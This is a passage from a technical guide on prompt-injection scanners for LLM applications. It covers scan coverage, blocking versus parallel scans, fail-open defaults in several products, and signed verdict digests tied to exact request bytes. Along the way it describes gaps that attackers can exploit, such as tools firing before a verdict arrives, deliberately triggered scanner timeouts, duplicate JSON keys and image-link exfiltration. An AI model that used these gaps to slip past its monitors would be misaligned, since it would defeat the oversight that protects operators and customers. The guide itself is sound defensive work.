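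A scanner with a larger context window can examine the whole prompt at once. Such a scanner is usually a judge model, which is slower and more expensive than the small classifier. An application could run the classifier on every window and use the judge only for long documents from outsiders. The recruiting service would run the slow scan once, when a candidate uploads a CV, so it wouldn't delay a recruiter's later questions about the scanned copy.

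The strictest fix is to send the model only text that the scanner inspected as a whole. With a 512-token scanner, the application would have to discard 91.5% of the prompt, which might include most of the candidate's work history. This fix suits a form field meant for a short answer, where a 512-token limit inconveniences almost nobody, but it would make a document assistant useless.

A less severe version removes only the windows that the scanner flags and sends the rest. This keeps most of the document but joins passages that were far apart, as in the directory script that deleted tildes. The application should therefore leave a clear marker where it removed text and scan the shortened document again. It should also tell the recruiter about the gap, because the model might conclude that the candidate had no experience in the missing years.

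### The order of the steps and its cost

These repairs work together only if every change to the text comes before the scan. For a document from an outsider, the order is:

```
text = decode(document)
repeat
    previous = text
    text = remove_hidden_characters(text)
    text = normalise(text)
until text = previous

for each window in split(text, scanner_tokeniser)
    if scan(window) is BLOCK
        stop

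request = assemble(instructions, text, question)
```

The variable `text` doesn't change after the loop, so the scanner and the model receive the same canonical copy.

For short messages, decoding and normalisation take negligible time compared with the scan, so an application should do both even if it has no time for anything else. The main exception is text that the application must reproduce exactly. A coding assistant that normalised a source file could change the program's behaviour or produce unwanted edits throughout the file. It should instead reject or report suspicious characters and leave the file unchanged.

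These problems affect some languages more than others. Many tokenisers split text in other languages into more tokens than the equivalent English, because their developers built the vocabularies mainly from English text. If a translated version of the 6,000-token prompt took 12,000 tokens, a truncating scanner would read 4.3% of it instead of 8.5%, and a windowed scan would need 24 windows instead of 12. Speakers of that language would get less protection from the truncating scanner, while the windowed scan would take longer and block more of their harmless documents.

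The scanner may also be less accurate in those languages, even if it reads every token. According to hipocap's copy of the model card, Meta tested both versions of Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages. It measured how reliably they ranked attacks above harmless texts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The larger version scored 0.998 in English and 0.995 in the multilingual test. The smaller scored 0.995 and 0.942, and Meta attributes its lower multilingual score to the lack of a multilingual base model of that size. These are Meta's own figures from a private test set, but they are a reason to use the larger, slower version if customers write in several languages.

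If an application translates all text into English for the scanner but sends the model the original, the scanner checks a different text from the one the model receives, and the translation may have softened or omitted an instruction. Sending the model the translation too gives both the same words, but translating takes an extra model call and may lose detail. A multilingual scanner is usually the better choice, although it can still misjudge text that it reads exactly as the model does.

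## What happens when the verdict arrives late or not at all?

A scanner that reads exactly the text the model receives can still fail to protect the application if the model acts on the text before the verdict arrives, or if the scanner times out and returns no verdict. The outcome in either case depends largely on settings, and several products by default favour speed or availability over safety.

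### Blocking and parallel scans

A blocking scan finishes before the model starts, as in the support wrapper. A parallel scan runs while the model is working. Suppose a scan takes 400 ms, and the model requests its first tool after 250 ms and finishes after 1,500 ms.

| Event | Blocking scan | Parallel scan |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts | 400 ms | 0 ms |
| Verdict arrives | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Model requests its first tool | 650 ms | 250 ms |
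| Model finishes | 1,900 ms | 1,500 ms |

The parallel scan saves the customer 400 ms, but the tool starts 150 ms before the verdict. If the tool issues a refund, a "block" verdict comes too late to stop the payment.

If the scan takes *s* and the model takes *m*, a blocking scan gives a total of *s* + *m* and a parallel scan gives whichever is longer, so scanning in parallel saves the shorter of the two. With a 50 ms classifier, that would save only 50 ms. With the 3.9-second judge from Lan and colleagues' comparison and a model that takes 1.5 seconds, it would cut the total from 5.4 to 3.9 seconds, but the model would finish all its work, including every tool call, 2.4 seconds before the verdict. More generally, if the model first requests a tool at time *t*, the tool runs before the verdict whenever *t* is less than *s*. Slow scanners therefore give developers the most reason to scan in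 parallel, but they also leave the most time for harm.

The application can keep much of the time saving by starting the scan and the model together but holding every tool call until the verdict arrives. In the example, the tool would wait from 250 to 400 ms, and the whole run would take 1,650 ms. The application would still pay for model calls that it later blocks, but no tool would run without a verdict.

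### The default in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel with the model call by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail triggers. The guardrail then raises an error that stops the run but doesn't reverse anything a tool has done.

Developers can make the scan blocking by setting `run_in_parallel` to false, an option proposed in 2025. OpenAI recommends this when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel scans when a quick response matters more than avoiding wasted work. The sample code in its guides sets the option to false, but a guardrail written without the option runs in parallel.

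The default is reasonable for a chatbot without tools, as long as the application holds the reply until the scan ends. It's a poor choice for the shop's refund agent unless the payment tool has its own check.

A blocking scan saves more in model costs the more often it blocks. The judge in the earlier example stopped about 13,000 of 100,000 daily requests, so running it first would avoid about 13% of calls to the main model. A scanner that blocked one request in a thousand would save almost nothing.

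### LiteLLM's four modes

LiteLLM's gateway lets the operator choose when each scan runs. LiteLLM describes four main modes:

| Mode | When the scan runs | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|
| `pre_call` | before the model call | yes, the call itself |
| `during_call` | alongside the model call | yes, the reply |
| `post_call` | after the model replies | yes, the reply, with exceptions for streaming |
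| `logging_only` | in the background after the call | no |

In `during_call` mode, the gateway holds the model's reply until the scan ends. A request to use one of the application's own tools is part of that reply, so a parallel scan is safer here than in the Agents SDK. The shop's application wouldn't receive the model's request for a refund until the message had passed the scan. Holding the reply doesn't stop tools that the model provider runs itself during the call.

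A scan that runs in parallel with the model call can't reliably redact text. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* explains that the gateway may send the request before the scanner's edits are ready, and recommends `pre_call` for masking. Blocking the reply doesn't protect a card number in the request, because the provider has already received it.

A scan may not save money even when it blocks a request. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a guide to using a scanner from the security company Gray Swan, a block in `during_call` mode keeps the reply from the user but doesn't cancel the model call, so the operator still pays for it in full. The guide recommends `pre_call` and `post_call` for blocking and `during_call` for monitoring.

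A `post_call` scan can also be useful for agents. The Gray Swan scanner checks replies even when they contain only tool calls, so it can stop a suspicious refund request before the application acts on it. It also receives the conversation, which helps it determine whether the customer asked for the refund.

The timing problem also arises with tools that the gateway calls on the model's behalf. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a Palo Alto Networks scanner that can check calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. One mode scans a tool's input before the tool runs, and another scans it during the run. For a payment tool, the second mode has the same weakness as a parallel scan of the customer's message.

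The `logging_only` mode, like AWS's detect mode, is for trials and only records what the scanner would have blocked. By default, the gateway doesn't scan the reply if the request scan failed or would have blocked the request. The operator therefore learns that a message looked like an attack but not whether the model's reply looked harmful. The `logging_only_continue_on_input_failure` setting makes the gateway scan the reply anyway.

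### Streamed replies

Most chat applications stream replies, showing the text while the model is still writing it. An application that scans the whole reply before showing it can't do this. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a customer would wait ten seconds for a reply of 1,000 tokens, plus the time for the scan.

If the application shows the text immediately and scans it in parallel, harmful text may appear briefly before the scan triggers, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for its separate Guardrails library. At 100 tokens a second, a scan that takes 400 ms lets another 40 tokens through, which is enough for someone's full name and address. The application can delete the text from the screen, but the customer may already have read or copied it.

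A reply can cause harm even if nobody reads it. In OWASP's example of an image link that sends a private conversation to an outside server, the leak happens as soon as the customer's browser loads the image. An application that streams text before scanning it should at least wait for the verdict before displaying images from outside addresses.

Microsoft (2023) offered delayed filtering on its Azure service only to approved customers, for uses such as summarising and search, because the delay could let some harmful text through. AWS lets developers choose it in a setting. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each piece of the reply until it has scanned it. The asynchronous mode sends each piece immediately and blocks later pieces once the scanner finds a problem, but it can't mask personal data.

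Releasing the reply in scanned pieces is a compromise between speed and safety, and the main decision is how large to make the pieces. The table assumes a reply of 1,000 tokens (about 4,000 characters) generated at 100 tokens a second, with each scan taking 400 ms.

| Text in each piece | Scans | Time until the first text appears |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 1 | 10.4 s |
| 200 tokens | 5 | 2.4 s |
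| 50 characters | 80 | about 0.5 s |

The smallest pieces give the quickest start, but the model would finish one about every 125 ms, while the scanner needs 400 ms for each. The scanner would keep falling further behind unless it could check at least four pieces at once. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters for agents on Bedrock, so a developer with a slower scanner or a limited quota may want to increase it. The number of scans also affects the bill. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which covers another gateway that uses AWS's scanner, describes the same trade-off between blocking earlier with smaller pieces and running fewer scans with larger ones.

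Small pieces also give the scanner less context. NVIDIA, whose NeMo Guardrails toolkit scans replies this way, suggests pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. Pieces of 128 tokens appear sooner, but the scanner may miss violations. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* uses 200-token pieces and includes the last 50 tokens of the previous piece in each check. The sample also turns on `stream_first`, which sends each piece to the user before the scan. A developer who wants the scan to come first has to turn it off.

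Holding back a few characters is enough for fixed formats. LiteLLM's gateway has a setting that withholds a chosen number of characters from the end of the text so far. A 16-digit card number with spaces is 19 characters long, so if the gateway always withholds the last 19, the scanner can recognise the whole number before the customer sees the first digit. This wouldn't work for harmful advice that develops over several paragraphs, because the customer would have read most of it by the time it became recognisable.

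Some scanners are built for streamed replies. *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a classifier that labels each token of the reply safe, controversial or unsafe, so the application doesn't have to collect a chunk of text before checking it. However, the classifier can use only the text written so far, and a sentence that starts harmlessly may become harmful later.

Streaming can also turn a blocking scan into one that only keeps records. On LiteLLM's gateway, a custom `post_call` scan normally runs after the customer has received the whole streamed reply, so it can't block anything. The gateway's built-in scanners instead hold the text until the complete reply has passed the scan. A developer who replaced a built-in scanner with custom code could therefore lose this protection without changing the mode. LiteLLM provides a separate function for custom code that filters the stream as it arrives.

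Portkey's gateway sends the verdict on a streamed reply in an extra message after the reply ends. The application then decides whether to show a warning, try again or do nothing. The gateway sends this message only if the developer turns off strict compatibility with OpenAI's format. If the developer leaves it on, the scan runs but the application never receives the verdict.

### When a scan returns no verdict

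A scan can fail because the scanner is down, the application has exceeded its quota, the network is slow or a setting is wrong. Letting the request through anyway is called failing open, and stopping it is called failing closed. The default varies between products, even between scanners on the same gateway.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library says the library continues by default if a check fails to run. LiteLLM's *XecGuard* describes a scanner from the security company CyCraft that stops by default in that case.

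| Scanner or library | If the scan fails, by default | Alternative setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | the request continues | the library raises an error |
| Gray Swan Cygnal | the request continues | the request fails |
| Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS | the request fails | the request continues after temporary errors |
| XecGuard | the request fails | the request continues |

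A company that replaced XecGuard with Gray Swan's scanner and kept the defaults would switch from failing closed to failing open. The two setups would behave the same in ordinary tests, so the developer would notice the difference only by making the scanner fail on purpose.

In OpenAI's library, a check that fails with an error returns false for "tripwire triggered", just like a check that found nothing. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of such an error. If a developer misspelled the name of the judge model, every check would fail and every message would appear clean, possibly for months. The strict setting, `raise_guardrail_errors`, would reveal the mistake on the first request.

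The Prisma AIRS scanner treats configuration errors differently from temporary failures. A rejected password or an invalid profile always stops the request, even if the operator has chosen to fail open. Under that setting, only rate limits, timeouts, network faults and server errors let a request through. The gateway then labels the response "unscanned", so the operator can count such requests and scan them later. This is better than using one setting for every error, because a wrong password will keep causing failures until someone corrects it.

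A scanner can also return something that isn't a usable verdict. LiteLLM treats a reply from Gray Swan's scanner as a failed check unless it contains a number from 0 to 1 and reports no error. This rule catches NaN, a special value that many programming languages use for a calculation with no valid result. Any test of whether NaN is at least 0.5 comes out false, so an application that checked only that threshold would treat NaN as a pass.

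Time limits need as much thought as errors. By default, Gray Swan's scanner has a 30-second limit and fails open, so during an outage a customer's message could wait half a minute for a blocking scan and then go through unscanned. A shorter limit reduces the wait but increases the number of missing verdicts. Lan and colleagues' judge took more than 6.5 seconds in its slowest 5% of cases, so a five-second limit would leave at least 5,000 of 100,000 daily requests without a verdict.

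Some verdicts never arrive because the scan never started. Kong's policy scans only input by default, so replies go unchecked until the operator changes the setting. LiteLLM lets operators restrict a scan to streamed or unstreamed requests, but anyone calling the gateway directly could then avoid the scan by sending the other kind. The gateway may also skip a Prisma AIRS scan of an MCP tool call if the application selected the scanner only for the original request. LiteLLM advises turning on a dedicated scan for every tool call.

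### Failing open or failing closed

The argument for failing open is availability. An application that fails closed stops working whenever its scanner does, even though nearly all its requests are harmless. Suppose the scanner fails on 0.1% of the shop's 100,000 daily requests, and one request in a thousand is an attack. If the failures are random, failing open lets through one additional attack every ten days. Failing closed prevents that attack but refuses about 100 harmless requests a day. The judge in the earlier example already misses about 17 attacks a day when working, so the additional risk looks small.

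This calculation assumes that failures are independent of attacks. But an attacker might cause a failure by using up a quota that all customers share, or by submitting text that takes too long to scan. The attacker can then choose which message goes unscanned, and the average failure rate becomes a poor measure of the risk. The calculation also treats all attacks as equally harmful, although one fraudulent refund may do more harm than many refused questions.

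The application can prevent some of these failures by giving each customer a separate quota and rejecting overlong messages before the scan. If the scanner fails twice on one message while handling others normally, the message itself is probably the cause, and the application should block it rather than treat the failures as a general outage.

When the judge is unavailable, the application can fall back on a small classifier running on its own machines, rather than letting all text through or blocking it all. It can also fail open for answers and closed for actions, so that during an outage the support assistant still explains the returns policy but doesn't issue refunds. For agents doing authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if the review of a sensitive action times out or becomes unavailable.

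### Which actions can tolerate a late verdict

An action can start before the verdict if the application can discard the result before it affects anyone.

| Action | Can it start before the verdict? |
|---|---|
| Writing a reply that the application holds back | yes |
| Searching the shop's own help articles | yes, if the search changes nothing |
| Showing streamed text to the customer | only if a brief harmful passage would do little damage |
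| Sending the provider a card number that the scan should mask | no |
| Opening a web address that the model has written | no, because the address can carry private data |
| Issuing a refund, sending an email or deleting a file | no |

Tools that only read information can be hard to classify. A search of the shop's own articles sends nothing outside the company, but a web search sends the query the model wrote to another service. Developers should consider where a tool sends data as well as whether it changes anything.

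The application has to delay any action that would be unsafe to take before the verdict arrives. OpenAI's SDK can pause a run before a sensitive tool call, store the run's state and resume it after a person approves the call. The wait may last hours, so an application that issues refunds should look up the order again before it pays, in case someone else has already refunded it.

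## How can an application make sure that it sends what it scanned?

The support wrapper scans the customer's message before it builds the final request, so its first scan covers only a small part of what the model receives. A corrected wrapper gathers everything the model will receive, scans it, and sends the provider exactly what it scanned.

The faulty order also appears in published examples. *Content moderation for AI applications*, a guide from Arcjet, which sells scanners, includes a chat service in which the customer's browser sends the whole conversation to the server. The server scans only the text of the last message, not its attached files or the earlier messages, and then passes the whole conversation to the model. The customer can alter the history before the browser sends it, so the server can't assume that it scanned those messages on an earlier turn. The shop should keep the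 history on its own server and include it in the scan.

Arcjet's guide recommends that developers scan the free-text field instead of the whole request. It makes sense to leave out session numbers and message identifiers. Arcjet separately recommends scanning tool results and retrieved documents before they enter the context, but the guide's chat example includes code to scan only the last message. A developer who copied it would have to add the other scans.

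### The corrected wrapper

```
function answer(customer, message):
    files    = download_links_once(message)
    history  = copy(load_conversation(customer))
    articles = search_help_centre(message)
    order    = look_up_order(customer)

    request = assemble(instructions, tools, history,
                       articles, order, files, message)

    repeat at most twice:
        body  = freeze(to_bytes(canonical(request)))
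        check = scan_request(body)

        if check.verdict is ALLOW:
            reply = send(body)
            return check_and_save(customer, body, reply)

        if check.verdict is REDACTED:
            request = check.request
        else:
            stop repeating

    return "Sorry, I can't help with that."
```

The wrapper fetches each file and record once and keeps the content. If the customer links to a photograph, the wrapper therefore puts the photograph itself in the request instead of its address. The program that downloads the photograph should have no access to the shop's internal systems, because the customer chooses the address. The wrapper also makes its own copy of the history, so that no other request can add to that copy during the scan.

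The wrapper assembles the request before the scan, so the scan covers the help articles, the tool definitions and the courier's note in the order record. Any summarising or cutting belongs inside `assemble`. The `scan_request` function can still check each document separately and skip the shop's own fixed instructions. The `canonical` function decodes and normalises the text, which must happen before a scan.

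The wrapper then turns the request into the bytes to send to the provider and stores them as a fixed byte string, which has no inner parts that other code can change. In many languages, making only the outer request object read-only isn't enough, because it can still contain an ordinary list of messages that other code can extend.

A wrapper that writes the bytes itself also avoids an ambiguity in JSON, the text format most providers use for requests. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, points out that when a JSON object contains the same field name twice, programs differ in which value they use. The scanner could therefore check one value while the provider uses the other. The wrapper should build its JSON from a structure that can hold each name only once, and reject any incoming JSON with repeated names.

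A redaction changes the request, so the wrapper builds a new body from the redacted copy and scans that too. If the second scan also finds something to redact, the customer gets a refusal. The second scan runs only for requests that needed redaction. The `check_and_save` function scans the reply as before and takes the customer's message from `body`, so the saved conversation contains the redacted version.

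The wrapper calls `send` only if the verdict is ALLOW. A block, an error or an unreadable result leads to the refusal on the last line, so the wrapper won't send text just because a developer forgot to handle one of these cases. Arcjet writes, "A timeout isn't a clean score." If the shop wants to answer simple questions during an outage, it can run a backup classifier inside `scan_request`.

The `send` function has to transmit `body` without rebuilding it. Many client libraries accept a list of messages and write the JSON themselves, sometimes with extra default settings. The shop can post the bytes directly or compare what the library is about to transmit with `body`. A retry with the same provider reuses the same bytes. If a backup provider needs a different format, the wrapper should build a new request and scan it.

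Only the wrapper should be able to call the model. In a small program, the developer can put the provider's access key and the `send` function in one module that only the wrapper uses. An agent's loop should use the wrapper too, since every tool result produces a new request.

The drawback of the new order is that the shop searches its help centre before it knows whether it will block the message, and the search receives the customer's card number before the scanner can remove it. If another company runs the search, or the search engine logs its queries, the shop should also keep the early scan of the message. That scan can block or redact a message, but the shop should still call the model only after the complete body passes its own scan.

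### Binding a verdict when different services scan and send

In a larger company, one service may scan requests and another may call the provider, with a queue or formatting code between them. The sending service then needs evidence that the scanner approved the exact request it is about to send, not an earlier version.

The scanner can provide this evidence with a cryptographic digest, a hash like those LiteLLM stores, but calculated from the whole request. SHA-256 is a standard method for calculating digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The scanner puts the digest and its verdict in a note, then signs the note with a secret key so that other programs can't forge or alter it.

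```
# scanning service
function issue_verdict(body):
    result = scan_request(body)
    note = {
        digest:  SHA256(body),
        verdict: result.verdict,
        policy:  result.policy_version,
        expires: now + 60 seconds,
        id:      random_id()
    }
    return note, sign(note, scanner_key)

# sending service
function send(body, note, signature):
    require signature_is_valid(note, signature)
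    require note.verdict is ALLOW
    require note.digest = SHA256(body)
    require note.policy = current_policy_version
    require now < note.expires
    require uses_left(note.id)
    return post_to_provider(body)
```

The sending service calculates the digest from the body it holds. If it read the digest from a label attached to the request, a program that changed the body could change the label to match. The service must also send the same copy of the body that it checked, because fetching the body from the queue again after the check would recreate the race.

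The policy version identifies the rules that the scanner applied. If the shop tightens its rules while a request is queued, the sending service rejects the old note and requests a new scan. The expiry time limits how long the sending service can rely on a note. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) places the expiry inside the signed part, so nobody can extend it without invalidating the signature.

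For a fixed text, the policy version matters more than the expiry, because the text behind the digest can't change. A recruiting service could reasonably accept a week-old verdict on a stored CV if the rules haven't changed. The expiry still helps if someone updates the scanner but forgets to change the version number.

The `id` field stops another program from sending one approved request repeatedly. Repetition is a serious danger for payments, but a repeated model call mostly wastes money if each tool has its own check. A strict limit of one use would also block a retry after a network fault. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence for agents that stores the number of remaining uses with each approval and deducts one before the tool runs. The shop could allow three uses, for the original attempt and two retries.

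Two common ways to sign the note are HMAC and digital signatures such as Ed25519. With HMAC, both services hold the same secret key, so an attacker who took over the sending service could forge approvals. With a digital signature, only the scanner holds the signing key, and the sending service has a public key that can only verify signatures. HMAC is adequate when one team runs both services on protected machines, but a digital signature is safer if outsiders can reach the sending service.

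The digest should cover the whole request body, including the model's name, the settings and the tool definitions. A team that uses an existing signing standard has to check that the signature covers the body. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard from the IETF, does not sign a request's content directly and relies on a separate digest field. If the team leaves that field out of the signature, the content can change while the signature remains valid.

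Both services should also calculate the digest from the same bytes. If they exchange structured data and each writes its own JSON, harmless formatting differences will produce different digests. Chueayen's rules for a consistent format cover the order of the fields, the spaces between them, whether accented letters are escaped, and whether a whole number is written as 1 or 1.0. Without such rules, the sending service would reject legitimate requests, and its developers might turn the check off.

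*Permit Receipts for Permit-Before-Commit Authorization of AI-Agent and Workload External Effects* (Lee, 2026) recommends two sets of test examples for this step. The first contains different ways of writing the same request, which should all produce the same digest. The second contains requests that differ in meaning, which should produce different digests.

### Why a valid signature isn't enough

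A signature identifies the program that approved a request but doesn't show that the program examined the right version. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a policy check that approves a payment to a merchant under a short name. A later component should replace the name with the merchant's account number but inserts an attacker's instead. If the system creates its signed permit after the replacement, the permit matches the fraudulent payment.

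The shop could make the same mistake by letting its formatting code calculate the digest. The digest would match the body when it was sent, even if the formatting code had added text that the scanner never received. The scanner should therefore calculate the digest itself, from the bytes it inspected.

Zheng and Yang let a component change a request after approval if a trusted source, such as a directory of merchants' accounts, confirms the change. In their tests, the complete system prevented harm in all 2,560 simulated attacks, while the strongest incomplete version failed in 65.6%. They wrote both the faults and the defence, and they present the results as a check that the system follows its own rules, not as an estimate of how well it would stop real attacks. Their approach suits payments better than free text, because a directory can confirm an account number but not that a summary preserves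 the meaning of the original. The shop should therefore scan the changed text again.

Signing separate parts of a request can reduce repeated scanning. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs each segment of a prompt together with labels such as its type and source. With a similar method, the recruiting service could scan a CV once, sign its text together with the policy version, and verify the signature each time the CV enters a request. But a component could still remove or reorder parts without invalidating their signatures, so the complete request needs its own digest.

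### Existing systems

Binding a verdict to a digest is an ordinary use of message authentication. Several recent systems apply it to AI agents, but most protect an agent's actions, such as sending an email, rather than the text that goes into a model.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes the closest working example, a system that controls agents' actions. Suppose an agent tries to email an invoice to an approver. A gateway writes the recipient, the channel, the user, the session and the version of the invoice in a fixed format and calculates an HMAC digest. A policy engine approves or denies that digest. A separate executor recalculates the digest, checks that the approval is recent and unused, and sends the email. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the digests no longer match and the executor refuses to send the email. The agent can't bypass the executor, because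 no other component can reach the email service.

Ma and Schmid tested the system with GPT-4o mini, which newer models have long surpassed. On 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% without a defence to 0.6%, while the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70% to 61%. These figures don't show how much the digest contributed, because the system also keeps sensitive data away from the model and applies rules about which actions to allow.

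Chueayen's design is closer to scan-then-call because it covers requests to language models. It defines a signed receipt that links a decision, such as ALLOWED or BLOCKED, to the SHA-256 digest of a request. However, the receipt is meant as evidence for a later audit. It has no expiry time, and it uses the digest of the request before redaction, so that someone with the original can verify it. If the shop's scanner removed a card number, the receipt would match the version with the number, not the one the model received. The shop could record both digests, but its sending service should check the digest of the redacted version.

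Chueayen's and Lee's documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Lee reports only a prototype tested on synthetic data.

Only people who trust the shop will accept a signature from its own scanner. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried to convince outsiders by running a scanner in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can sign a statement about which code it ran. The statement includes a digest of the user's input and the agent's response. In 210 trials, they altered the scanner's code, the signed statement or the response, and verification detected every change.

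Creating each statement took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. Scans and replies took 25% to 38% longer in the protected environment, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical small one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses signed statements in a similar way to certify that a monitoring model judged one exact output. The shop doesn't need any of this to connect two of its own services. It can calculate and sign a digest instead, which takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary server.

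### What the sender's check can and can't detect

The sending service can detect a change only if it alters the body or the signed note.

| What happens | Does the sender's check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Another service edits the request after the scan | yes |
| Retry code restores the unredacted message | yes |
| Someone reuses a verdict from another request or an older policy | yes |
| The provider adds a stored conversation | no |
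| The provider inserts a stored prompt | no |
| The content behind a web address changes | no |
| The provider's chat template adds markers or instructions | no |
| The scanner cuts off or misreads part of the body | no |
| A program calls the provider without using the sending service | no |

Stored conversations are a common case. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes two identifiers that an application can send instead of the earlier messages, one for the previous response and one for a whole conversation. The digest would then cover the identifier and the new message but not the history. OpenAI also lets applications turn storage off and send the full history themselves. This doesn't increase the number of billed input tokens, because OpenAI charges for the earlier tokens in a chain of responses either way. The shop should also shorten long conversations itself before the scan, instead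 of having OpenAI compact them on its servers.

Sending the full history leaves a smaller gap. In OpenAI's example with storage off, the application receives the model's encrypted reasoning and returns it on the next turn. The digest covers the encrypted text, but the scanner can't read it, so it would miss any instruction that the reasoning repeats from a document. The shop has to accept this risk or leave the reasoning out where the provider allows it.

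A stored prompt causes the same problem, since the request contains only the prompt's identifier and the values to insert, such as the customer's name. OpenAI plans to shut this feature down on 30 November 2026. Its *Migrate from prompt objects* tells developers to move the text into their own code so that they can review and test changes with the rest of the product. This also puts the instructions back in the request body, where the scanner and the digest cover them. If the shop stores prompts with another provider, it should move them into its code too, or at least name a fixed version that nobody can edit.

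The digest also can't cover the chat template, which the provider applies later, and it can't ensure that the scanner and the model interpret the same bytes in the same way.

The company can prevent direct calls by giving the provider's key only to the sending service and blocking other machines from contacting the provider, or it can have a gateway block them. Lee warns that adding a verification library to an application doesn't prove that every call goes through the library.

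### Tests a team can run

A team can run most tests with a fake scanner and a fake provider that record everything they receive. The basic test compares a digest calculated when the scan starts with one calculated just before the request leaves. In the original support wrapper, the two digests would differ on every request. The corrected wrapper can keep logging both in normal use and raise an alarm if they differ.

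These logs can expose private data if the team also records digests of short fields. Chueayen warns that an attacker can hash likely values until one matches. The last digit of a 16-digit card number is a check digit calculated from the others, so an attacker who knows the first six digits has only a billion possibilities to try. An ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. An HMAC digest with a secret key prevents this.

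The application should record coverage for each field as well as for the whole request. In the recruiters' assistant, someone who saw only a total of 70% couldn't tell whether the unscanned 30% was the company's own instructions or a new field that a colleague had filled with text from candidates. An alarm for any field with no coverage would identify the new one immediately.

Marker strings test whether these measurements are right. The team puts a harmless, unique string into one field at a time and checks who receives it:

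```
for each field in [message, history, article, order_note,
                   file, tool_definition, tool_result]:
    for each position in [start, end]:
        marker = random_letters()
        run_assistant(with marker at position in field)
        if fake_provider received marker:
            require fake_scanner received marker
```

Markers at the end of the text can show that the application cut it before scanning. The fake scanner won't reveal a length limit or a redaction fault, so the team should also use the real scanner to run the earlier tests with a forbidden word and a made-up card number. The team should then repeat the card test after a retry.

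To look for race conditions, the team makes the fake scanner wait ten seconds. During the wait, someone edits the help article, replaces the photograph behind the link and sends a message from another device. The provider should receive nothing during the wait, and no tool should run. Afterwards, the provider should receive the same versions that the scanner received.

The team should then make the scanner fail in several ways, such as a timeout, a refused password, an empty reply and a score that isn't a number. The provider should receive nothing in each case, unless the team has chosen a fallback. For signed verdicts, Lee lists further cases that the sender should reject, including a missing note, an invalid signature, an unknown signer, a different digest, an expired note, an old policy and a repeated use.

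Zheng and Yang also removed individual checks from their system, and each removal allowed between 4 and 24 of their 128 groups of faults to cause harm. The shop can do this on a small scale by deleting the expiry check from a test copy of the sending service. If every test still passes, the team has no test for expired notes.

To find calls that skip the wrapper, a company can start by searching its code for the provider's web address, the provider's client library and the name of the setting that holds the access key. An automated rule can then reject new code that contains any of these outside the sending service. The search won't find a script on an employee's laptop or a service whose code is stored elsewhere.

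The provider's usage records can help find those calls. Chueayen notes that a set of receipts can't show that a decision is missing, and that detecting one requires a record from someone other than the issuer. If the sending service logged 100,000 calls in a day, retries included, and the provider recorded 100,900, the other 900 came from somewhere else, perhaps the nightly job that summarises complaints.

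The same records help detect text that the provider added to a request. The team can estimate how many tokens the body should contain and compare this with the number the provider reports. Small differences mean little, and the bill may not include every added token, since Anthropic doesn't charge for those it adds itself. But if the records show 12,000 tokens for a body of about 7,500, the team should check whether the request refers to a stored conversation or prompt.

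## What changes when a gateway or provider runs the scan as part of the call?

The corrected wrapper protects the shop only if its developers write it properly and every program uses it. A gateway or the model provider can take over much of this work by scanning the request on its way to the model. A provider can also train a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing its input. These designs bring the check closer to the model input but give the shop less control over the rules and less information about the results.

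### Scanning in a gateway

A gateway receives the final request, so it can scan the history and help articles along with the customer's message and forward the same copy to the provider. Once an administrator turns the scan on, it also covers the nightly job that summarises complaints, even though that job's developer wrote no scanning code. But the gateway can scan only calls that pass through it, and an employee with a separate access key can still call the provider directly. The provider may also add text, such as a stored conversation, after the gateway forwards the request.

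How much of the request a gateway scans depends on its settings. The gateway from TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, removes the system instructions before it passes text to all but one of the scanners it supports. This prevents false alarms about the developer's own instructions, but if the recruiters' assistant places CVs in the system instructions, those scanners never receive them. The gateway scans the rest of the conversation by default, so a developer can't forget to run the scan, but an application can add a setting to its request that limits the scan to the last message. WSO2, another gateway supplier, lets the operator choose which part of the request to scan, and scans all of it if the operator leaves the setting empty.

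TrueFoundry's gateway redacts personal data before the model call, then checks for prompt injection while the model is working. If that check fails, the gateway cancels the call. But another passage in TrueFoundry's documentation describes input scans as always running before the call, so a team should test the timing with a deliberately slow scanner. The gateway skips reply scans when the application streams the reply, so a chat assistant would have to turn streaming off or scan its replies separately.

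An operator can set the gateway to fail open or fail closed. TrueFoundry calls failing open the "safest default" because an outage at the scanning service doesn't stop the application, but an agent that issues refunds should fail closed.

### Naming the guardrail in a Bedrock call

Bedrock can run the scan inside the model call. AWS explains that the developer adds a guardrail's identifier and version to the request, which works with both InvokeModel and Converse, with or without streaming. The application no longer has to interpret the scan's verdict and decide what to send, so a mistake in the wrapper's `if` statements can't let a blocked message reach the model.

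The guardrail can also mask personal data in the prompt before the model receives it. AWS originally offered masking only for replies, so the guardrail had to either block a prompt containing a card number or let it through.

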